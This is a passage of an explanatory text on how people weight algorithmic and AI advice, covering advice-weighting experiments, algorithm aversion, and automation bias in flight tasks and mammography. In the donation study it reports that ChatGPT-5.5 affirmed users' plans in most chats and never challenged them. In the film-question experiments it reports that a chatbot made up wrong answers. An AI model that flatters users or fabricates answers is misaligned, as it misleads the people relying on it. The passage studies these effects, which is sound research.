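A sensible person would give advice more or less weight depending on whether they or the advisor had more information in each case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people instead give it roughly the same weight every time, which they call naive advice weighting. They tested this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026) by having participants predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

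Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas a day, and the manager knows that a festival will add 40 on one of those days. Her best forecast for that day is 140. If she gives the algorithm her usual weight of 0.5, she ends at 120 and leaves out half of the festival's effect. On an ordinary day she might guess 120 for no good reason, and the same weight gives 110, which keeps half of her error. Her usual weight is therefore too high when she has useful information that the algorithm lacks, and too low when she has nothing to add.

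The participants behaved much like this manager, and the habit raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used, and error fell by 25 per cent. A third experiment discouraged averaging and had people use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34 per cent.

Knowing about a skew is private information of the same kind. If a recruiter knows that a tool scores some candidates four points too low, she can add the four points back. If she instead cuts the tool's weight from 0.4 to 0.2, her ratings of those candidates are still 0.8 points too low, and she loses part of the benefit of the tool's accurate scores for everyone else.

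Professional training does not guarantee better use of advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. According to Kovach and colleagues' account of the study, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and, in the model that best fitted their judgments, also overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

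### Learning that an advisor is skewed

The recruiter has to discover the skew before she can add back the right number of points. Suppose the tool's noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, its skew is 4 points, and she learns the correct score after each application. The tool's average error over *n* applications from the region has a standard error of 10/√*n*, so she needs about 25 of them before the skew is two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for telling a pattern from chance. If one applicant in ten comes from the region, she has to process about 250 applications and record the results.

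Without the correct scores, she can compare the tool's scores only with her own. If the noise in her scores has a spread of 20, the difference between the two scores has a spread of √(100 + 400), or about 22. She then needs about 125 applications from the region to learn that she and the tool consistently disagree, and she still cannot tell which of them is skewed.

Few experiments give people numbers that all err in the same direction and let them learn from the results. (An advisor with a declared conflict of interest is a different case, because the declaration reveals the likely direction of error at the start.) The closest evidence concerns an assistant that is wrong every time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. The students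 then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The instructions to students warned them all that the chatbot might not always be correct.

The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because the students who learnt the correct answer after each question were randomly selected. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the chatbot always argued against that answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students adopted the wrong answer.

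| | After four correct recommendations | After four wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Four errors were enough to remove most of the assistant's influence when there was feedback. Without feedback, its record had no detectable effect, and the apparent advantage of the bad record in conversations could be due to chance.

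Feedback worked less well when students were unsure of themselves. On the last question of the first experiment, their confidence was low, averaging about 21 per cent. All of them had received feedback, yet 61 per cent of those who had seen the assistant fail four times still adopted its answer. In the second experiment, which was identical except that it gave no feedback, the figure was 89 per cent. A recruiter who has learnt that a tool is unreliable may likewise keep following it on the applications she finds hardest to judge.

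The students trusted the assistant a good deal at first, then lost trust as its errors accumulated. This agrees with Yaniv and Kleinberger, who found that advisors form a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. But people can lose trust in a source without correcting for its skew. If a source is always wrong about two-option questions, they can correct for it by choosing the other option. Jones and colleagues cannot tell whether any students did this on the last question, because a student who reversed the advice and one who ignored it would both keep their first answer. The students who had seen only wrong advice and received feedback knew that the assistant was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations.

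People can sometimes judge advice without feedback. On the first question in the second experiment, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded 88 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 54 per cent when its answer was false. The students knew enough to resist some of the false arguments. Earlier studies had found the same ability, and Jones and colleagues discuss the likely clues: a very wide range of possible answers, an absurd guess, or a good guess that reminds people of something they half knew. A constant error of four points provides none of these clues. In another earlier study, people trusted advisors who confidently agreed with them. If recruiters do the same, a tool that has learnt their skew from their past decisions will seem especially reliable to them.

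The AI in the face experiment was skewed towards "over 21". It correctly labelled about 83 per cent of the people over 21 but only 70 per cent of those under 21, so "over 21" was the weaker evidence. If the AI's errors are independent of the participant's, then by Bayes' rule "over 21" should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or 2.8, while "under 21" should divide them by 0.70/0.17, or 4.1. Participants should therefore have responded more strongly to "under 21", but they moved further towards "over 21". Kovach and colleagues found no sign that this changed over the 160 rounds, in which participants never learnt anyone's true age.

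About half of the participants saw the 83 and 70 per cent figures in every round, and they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others. When asked afterwards how often each label had been correct, they estimated 71 per cent for "over 21" and 62 per cent for "under 21". The true figures were 73 and 80 per cent, so they wrongly thought the "over 21" label was more reliable. They may have taken the 83 per cent as the reliability of that label, when it is the share of people over 21 whom the AI labelled correctly. But participants who never saw the figures made the same mistake, so this confusion cannot be the whole explanation.

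## Whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine

Many people say they distrust advice from machines, but most experiments that measure what people do with the advice find little sign that they give it less weight, and several find the opposite. A Gallup survey described in Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* found that 79 per cent of Americans have confidence in financial advisors, while fewer than 30 per cent trust AI for financial guidance. If this distrust carried over into decisions, people would give an AI's advice less weight and so absorb less of its skew.

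### Aversion and appreciation

The idea that people resist algorithms goes back at least to the 1950s, when clinical psychologists disbelieved evidence that simple formulas predicted better than they did. A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the term "algorithm aversion" widely known. Their participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Some first saw how well the algorithm, the human or both had performed, and a control group saw no results. The algorithm was more accurate on average but not perfect. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, although they tolerated their own mistakes or another participant's, and that this made them less accurate.

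Participants in the control groups, who had seen no mistakes, either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Later authors nevertheless often cited the study as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues tested whether the source alone changes the weight people give to advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. An average is both a summary of human opinion and the output of a very simple algorithm, so the experimenters could truthfully say the advice came from people or from an algorithm. They repeated the comparison with other tasks.

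| Task | Participants | Weight when the advice came from "people" | Weight when it came from "an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with one other participant as the human advisor | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

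Labeling advice as coming from an "algorithm" raised the weight people gave it by between 0.12 and 0.16. If a hiring tool marked one region down by four points, that extra weight would add about half a point of skew to the final ratings. Researchers expected the opposite effect. In a survey offering a possible $100 bonus for accuracy, 119 of them saw the materials for the dating task and predicted, on average, that the algorithm would get 0.14 less weight than people.

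People can show appreciation in this sense and still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people. If errors are independent and there is no skew, the best weights are 0.5 for the single person and almost 1 for the average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it. A weight as low as 0.34 would make sense only if the 314 people shared a skew of about 1.4 times the spread of one person's errors.

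### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback, and their results agree with those from Dietvorst's control groups. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports a similar pattern in three investment experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but the difference shrank when they could see how the investments were performing. Merkle attributes this to the outcomes distracting them from the quality of the recommendations.

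People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is another person's judgment or their own. Logg and colleagues borrowed a task from Dietvorst's paper, in which people estimate how a US state ranks by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data on the state, 403 participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent of those whose alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66 per cent of those whose alternative was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, and the difference arose because people thought more highly of their own estimates than of a stranger's. An experiment that asks people to choose between themselves and a machine therefore mixes algorithm aversion with egocentric discounting, the tendency to favour one's own judgment over advice from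 any source.

Experts may show little preference for algorithmic advice because they discount advice from any source. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the photograph task and three forecasts, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. If the advice had been skewed, discounting it would have protected the professionals from much of the skew. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

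The subject of the advice can matter too. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied more on friends than on software to recommend books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor more often than a computer. On logic problems, people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer. The song and dating tasks may not be true exceptions to this pattern, because participants were predicting a chart position or another person's opinion rather than what they themselves would enjoy.

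Meta-analyses also disagree. Darrah and colleagues' meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments found algorithm appreciation. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only rate advice, from decision-makers, who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" among the decision-makers. The results may differ because the studies compare machines with different kinds of human advisors. A consumer study may set an AI against a doctor or a financial advisor, whereas the human advisors in Logg's experiments were ordinary participants. People who prefer a qualified professional to a program of unknown quality aren't necessarily prejudiced against machines.

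The answer also varies in finance. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans saw forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They favoured human analysts, though women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI's forecasts than others did.

### What people say they prefer and what they do

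Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes measured both which advisor people preferred and how much advice influenced them. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes their three investment experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people and real gains and losses. Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made provisional investments, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned advisor and could change the amount. In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations changed their investments about as much as the human's did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human advisor but were no less influenced by the AI.

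An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), gives more detail on what appear to be the first two experiments. The 138 participants in one played 32 rounds, and the 578 in the other played 26. The average weight of advice was 0.43, close to the figure in the pension experiment. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average preference was 57, only slightly in favor of humans. The few participants with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of advisor they preferred. Distrust of AI may therefore offer some protection against skewed advice, but it seems to do so only when it is strong.

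Research on telling photographs of real faces from synthetic ones also hints that attitudes can matter. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at this task when guided by an AI, but not when guided by humans. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so the enthusiasts may have differed from the sceptics in other ways.

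Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks sensible, which could explain why they prefer a human advisor but follow an AI just as readily. Merkle's results fit this explanation. When participants could choose their advisor, most picked the professional, even though those who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often. Participants apparently doubted what an AI could do until they saw its recommendations. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people also viewed ethical advice from an AI more favourably once they had seen examples of it.

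Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from AI?*, divide the response to advice into the same two steps as Himmelstein: whether to use it and how far to move toward it. People's beliefs about the AI's performance affect their trust in its advice, but those who accept the advice treat it much like advice from a human peer. On this account, distrust keeps some people from using an AI's advice but does little to reduce its influence on those who do use it.

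An AI can even have more influence than a human advisor. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that 3,700 people took part and earned more if they chose well. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30, a pass-through of about 50 points. Human advisors also moved choices towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. Unlike Logg's participants, these people did not receive identical advice from both sources, so the chatbot may have had more influence because of what it wrote.

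### Better ratings but no effect on donations

In an experiment from November 2026, people preferred the AI, but their behaviour again did not match their ratings. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others did so with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The experimenters truthfully told everyone which kind of advisor they had.

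Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. Yet average donations were £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are so imprecise that the AI might have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

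When the advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. Donations could hardly reflect a difference that small, so this result doesn't show that people resisted the AI.

When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. Participants hardly encountered this skew, because in conversation the model accommodated what they said they wanted. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors, and never openly challenged it. Auditing the model only with direct questions would therefore have overstated the skew its users encountered. Advice that adapts to its listener is a poor test of whether people absorb a fixed skew, such as that of a scoring tool that gives the same number whatever the recruiter thinks.

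### Advice that points the way people already lean

People may distrust an AI only when it gives certain kinds of advice, a pattern known as asymmetric aversion. *Investment Decisions in the Age of AI*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics with 384 participants, found that people favoured human advice over an AI's only when the advice was to invest less. One student project is weak evidence, but research on health advice also suggests that content matters. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) found that people considered nurses more credible than AI, but that how intuitive the advice seemed often mattered more than who gave it. If so, people will resist a skew less when it agrees with their intuitions.

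If people discount a machine's advice more in one direction than the other, advice with no skew could still skew their decisions. Suppose an unskewed AI is equally likely to advise an investor to put in £100 more or £100 less than she planned. If she gives its advice a weight of 0.4 when the AI recommends investing more and 0.3 when it recommends investing less, she invests £40 more half the time and £30 less the other half, which averages to £5 more than she planned. If the AI were skewed, she would absorb a larger share of a skew towards investing more than of one towards investing less.

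People who use advisors repeatedly can also choose which one to keep. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments in which 1,351 people chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know. People tend to favour the option that does better most of the time, even when it does worse on average. Suppose option A pays £1 more than option B in nine rounds out of ten, and £20 less in the tenth. A earns £1.10 less per round than B on average, but an advisor that always recommends A will look right in nine rounds out of ten.

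Participants could take advice from experienced human players, who shared this tendency, or from an algorithm. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others recommended the option that did better most of the time. With either kind of algorithm, participants learnt to prefer whichever advisor reinforced their tendency, and this often overturned their initial preference for a human or an algorithm. The effect depended on how easily participants could tell which advisor was right more often.

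Feedback helped students recognise a bad chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but here it led people towards the skewed advisor. This happened because participants judged advisors by how often they were right, while the skew lay in rare, large losses. If recruiters choose tools in a similar way, a recruiter who already marks down applicants from a region may keep a tool that does the same and reject a corrected one.

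### Does aversion remove skew?

Distrust protects people most clearly when it stops them from consulting the machine. Someone who always picks a human advisor absorbs none of an AI's skew, though she takes on whatever skew the human has. But many workers can't choose. A recruiter whose employer puts an AI score at the top of each file gets the advice whether she wants it or not, as Musso and Kappes's participants did.

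Advice may also influence people who reject it. Salvador (2026) reports an experiment with 440 people in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Disagreement from an AI was linked to lower confidence in their own judgment, and confidence fell further among those who rejected its advice. People usually give numerical advice more weight when they are unsure, so those who lost confidence could be easier to influence next time.

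Where aversion does lower the weight people give to advice, it reduces the influence of good and bad advice alike. In the earlier example, the judge's errors have a spread of 20, and the advisor's have a spread of 10 and a skew of 10. If the judge would give the advice a weight of 0.4 from a person but only 0.3 from an algorithm, her aversion reduces the skew in her decisions from 4 points to 3 but raises her mean squared error from 176 to 214. The lower weight would make her more accurate only if the advisor's skew were above about 25 points.

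People who turn against a tool after seeing it make a mistake may end up choosing the wrong tool. Suppose a recruiter learns the correct score after each of 100 applications from one region. One tool has no skew, but its noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. Another has half that noise but marks every applicant down by four points. She is almost certain to see the first tool miss by more than 20 points at least once, but has only about a 7 per cent chance of seeing the second do so. If she abandons a tool after one miss that large, she will probably drop the unskewed tool and keep the skewed one. That is a reasonable choice for any single application, because the second tool is usually closer to the correct score, but it subjects all 100 applicants to the same four-point skew.

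## Following wrong yes-or-no recommendations

When advice comes as a label or an alarm, researchers can measure its influence by how often people follow it when it is wrong. The best-known measurement is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). In the paper's simulated flight task, described earlier, an automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

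Students with a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students obeyed the aid's wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges and the map contradicted those instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students obeyed all six wrong instructions, and only one obeyed none.

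The aid still improved performance overall. According to Skitka's report for NASA, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. An employer who looked only at the totals would miss that the aid caused errors people almost never made alone. If all 12 failures had involved one kind of event, students would have handled that kind much worse with the aid than without it.

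### Why people stop checking

Attention is part of the explanation. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target throughout, so they had to look away from it to check the gauges, and an aid that announces most events makes checking seem unnecessary. In their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both depend on where people direct their attention. A person with several tasks attends to those the machine doesn't handle, and so looks less at the evidence behind its recommendations.

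Eye-tracking shows a similar shift in radiologists. In a study by Gommers and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Focusing on flagged areas helps when the AI flags the right ones, but radiologists then pay less attention to a tumour it has missed.

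Attention may not explain everything. The students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not visibly help their main task. People also act on a prompt without weighing the other evidence. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots may not realise they skipped the check, since Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

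Some people also treat the machine as a colleague who shares responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

High reliability makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose a check takes one minute, and catching a wrong recommendation saves ten minutes later. If the tool is wrong in 6 per cent of cases, the average check saves only 0.6 minutes, so it makes sense not to check. But if all the errors fall on one kind of case, which makes up 6 per cent of the total, a user who knows only the average error rate will also skip the checks that would each save ten minutes.

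Telling users that a tool is less reliable than they think may not be enough. The students already underestimated their aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known clinical test. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category, and gave each their own category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

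| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, the gaps amount to a pass-through of 60, 57 and 37 percentage points. The gaps compare radiologists given right advice with radiologists given wrong advice, not with radiologists reading alone, so they don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60 per cent unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have scored 75 per cent, the drop was 55 points and the rise only 5.

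*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. A real tool would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Its users might be less suspicious and follow a larger share of its errors, although it would make fewer of them.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' performance both without and with a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with it. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

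On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. But on the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three prompts, two scored at 35 out of 100 for suspicion and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

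A higher threshold for recalling patients could explain both changes. In the signal detection model, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.8 standard deviations to produce the change on the missed cancers, and by about 0.5 to produce the change on the false alarms. The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On the missed cancers they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of only 6 per cent. This suggests that they looked at much the same evidence and judged it differently, though fixation counts are a rough measure of attention. The readers always did the AI reading second, so they may have become more reluctant to recall patients for some reason other than the AI.

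False alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans. On scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without the AI and 23 per cent of the time with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

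Other clinical figures are lower. In a 2026 study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these diagnoses, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of the cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for a computerised diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases.

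These rates measure different things. The 6 per cent covers only clinicians who had already reached the right decision and then reversed it. The figure for heart traces also includes clinicians who might have made the same mistake alone, and those who never formed a view of their own. To measure how much harm a faulty tool does, a hospital needs to compare errors made with and without the tool on the same cases, as in the flight simulation and the study by Taib and colleagues.

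### Whether experience protects

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0 when the suggested category was too high, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. But even the very experienced, who had more than 15 years' practice on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

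Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against missed warnings. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study ignored the AI's false alarms, and the screening readers in Britain, most of whom had long careers, cleared more of the healthy cases it had flagged. But the British readers missed far more cancers when the AI gave no warning. An expert can inspect a flagged spot and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, she has no particular spot to check. If this holds in general, a senior recruiter will catch many applications that a tool wrongly marks as weak, but few of the good ones it fails to point out.

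The engine-fire simulation is a counterexample, because almost every professional pilot acted on a false alarm. To check it, the pilots would have had to look up other indicators during an apparent emergency, while a radiologist has the flagged spot in front of her.

The most skilled people can lose the most accuracy when they use a machine advisor. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the aid, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but skilled readers do have more accuracy to lose, because they would have found more of those cancers without the aid.

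Experts may also be less aware of the influence. Requarth recounts an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents averaging seven to nine years' experience were swayed as much as undergraduates, but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it. The experiment involved no machine, so it is only loosely comparable to AI advice, but it suggests that employers can't rely on their staff to report how much a tool sways them.

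### Workload, time pressure and accountability

Doing several tasks at once, as hospital staff often do, encourages complacency, and adding prompts to prevent missed cancers could increase their workload. In the British study, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none, though the cases with many prompts may have been harder.

There is less evidence on time pressure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) summarises experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives removed this pattern.

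A second person does not seem to help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, and the pairs obeyed as many wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Students whose training explained both kinds of error obeyed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Someone who knows about the problem can check an instruction when it appears, but has to watch the gauges constantly to catch an event the aid doesn't announce.

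Results on accountability are mixed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their employer demands.

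### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

Many decisions allow a third response, "I don't know." Marcoccia and colleagues tested how chatbot advice affects this response in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up a wrong answer.

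In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In the second, where the chatbot's answers were all prerecorded and wrong, the share of questions declined fell from 44 to 3 per cent. Across the conditions with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. One experiment also asked participants how confident they were, and average confidence without money at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

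The last experiment showed the advice automatically, as search engines now do. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the reported percentages of declined and correct answers.

| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake, no AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
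| No money at stake, AI answer shown | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Money at stake, no AI | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Money at stake, AI answer shown | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without money at stake, the AI's answers led people to give 54 more wrong answers per 100 questions. On balance, 34 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a correct answer. An experiment that forced everyone to answer would have missed the larger part of this effect, because people who said "I don't know" would have had to guess.

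Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. They overrode the displayed advice more often, and in the earlier experiments, where they had to request advice, they requested it less. Still, at these rates, the average participant with AI would lose 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for one without it.

This looks very different from the judge-advisor experiments, in which people move only about two-fifths of the way towards advice. In those experiments, people who already have an estimate give it more weight than the advice, which is called egocentric discounting. One likely reason for the difference is that many participants here would otherwise have left the question blank, so they had no answer of their own to weigh against the advice.

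Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no easy way of knowing that. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly, so people used to such models could reasonably expect a correct answer. The experiments show that people could not tell when the chatbot was making things up. They do not show whether people would decline as rarely with an AI that is usually right, and the 9 per cent accuracy does not indicate how accurately people answer ordinary questions with AI.

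### Errors confined to one kind of case

Suppose a tool is wrong on every scan of one unusual kind, which makes up 5 per cent of the total, and right on all the others. A doctor who carefully checks one scan in ten will catch an error about once in 200 scans, just as often as if the tool failed on a random 5 per cent. To tell the two patterns apart, she has to notice what several errors have in common, and catching even three takes about 600 scans. Until then, she will probably treat the tool as 95 per cent reliable on every scan, which is slightly too low for most scans and far too high for the unusual kind.

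The pattern is even harder to find without prompt feedback. Taib and colleagues needed pathology results or three years of follow-up to establish which cases were cancer, so a reader who misses a cancer today may not learn of it for years, or ever. People can also follow a consistent error when it is easy to see, as students did in the tissue-sample task. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that people do this task well without help.

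In most of the clinical experiments, the AI's errors are spread across cases and often include both wrong yeses and wrong noes. These experiments can show how readily people follow a single wrong recommendation, but the consequences depend on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a hiring tool mislabels 100 of 1,000 applications, and recruiters who would have judged them all correctly follow 60 of the wrong labels. If half of those 60 labels are "reject" and half are "accept", 30 good applicants are rejected, 30 weak ones are accepted, and the total accepted stays the same. If all 100 wrong labels are "reject" and fall among the 200 applicants from one region, 60 of those 200 are wrongly rejected.

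The rate of 60 in 100 might also change as the same error recurs, especially if recruiters find out the correct answers. People have little chance to learn such a pattern in an experiment with a dozen scattered errors.

Scattered errors can produce a skew if people follow them more readily in one direction. In the British mammography study, the AI wrongly cleared 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 healthy cases. If the readers had followed both kinds of error equally, the extra recalls would have roughly offset the missed ones. Instead, they recalled roughly four or five fewer of the cancers and two or three fewer of the healthy cases.

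## Recommendations that favour one group over another

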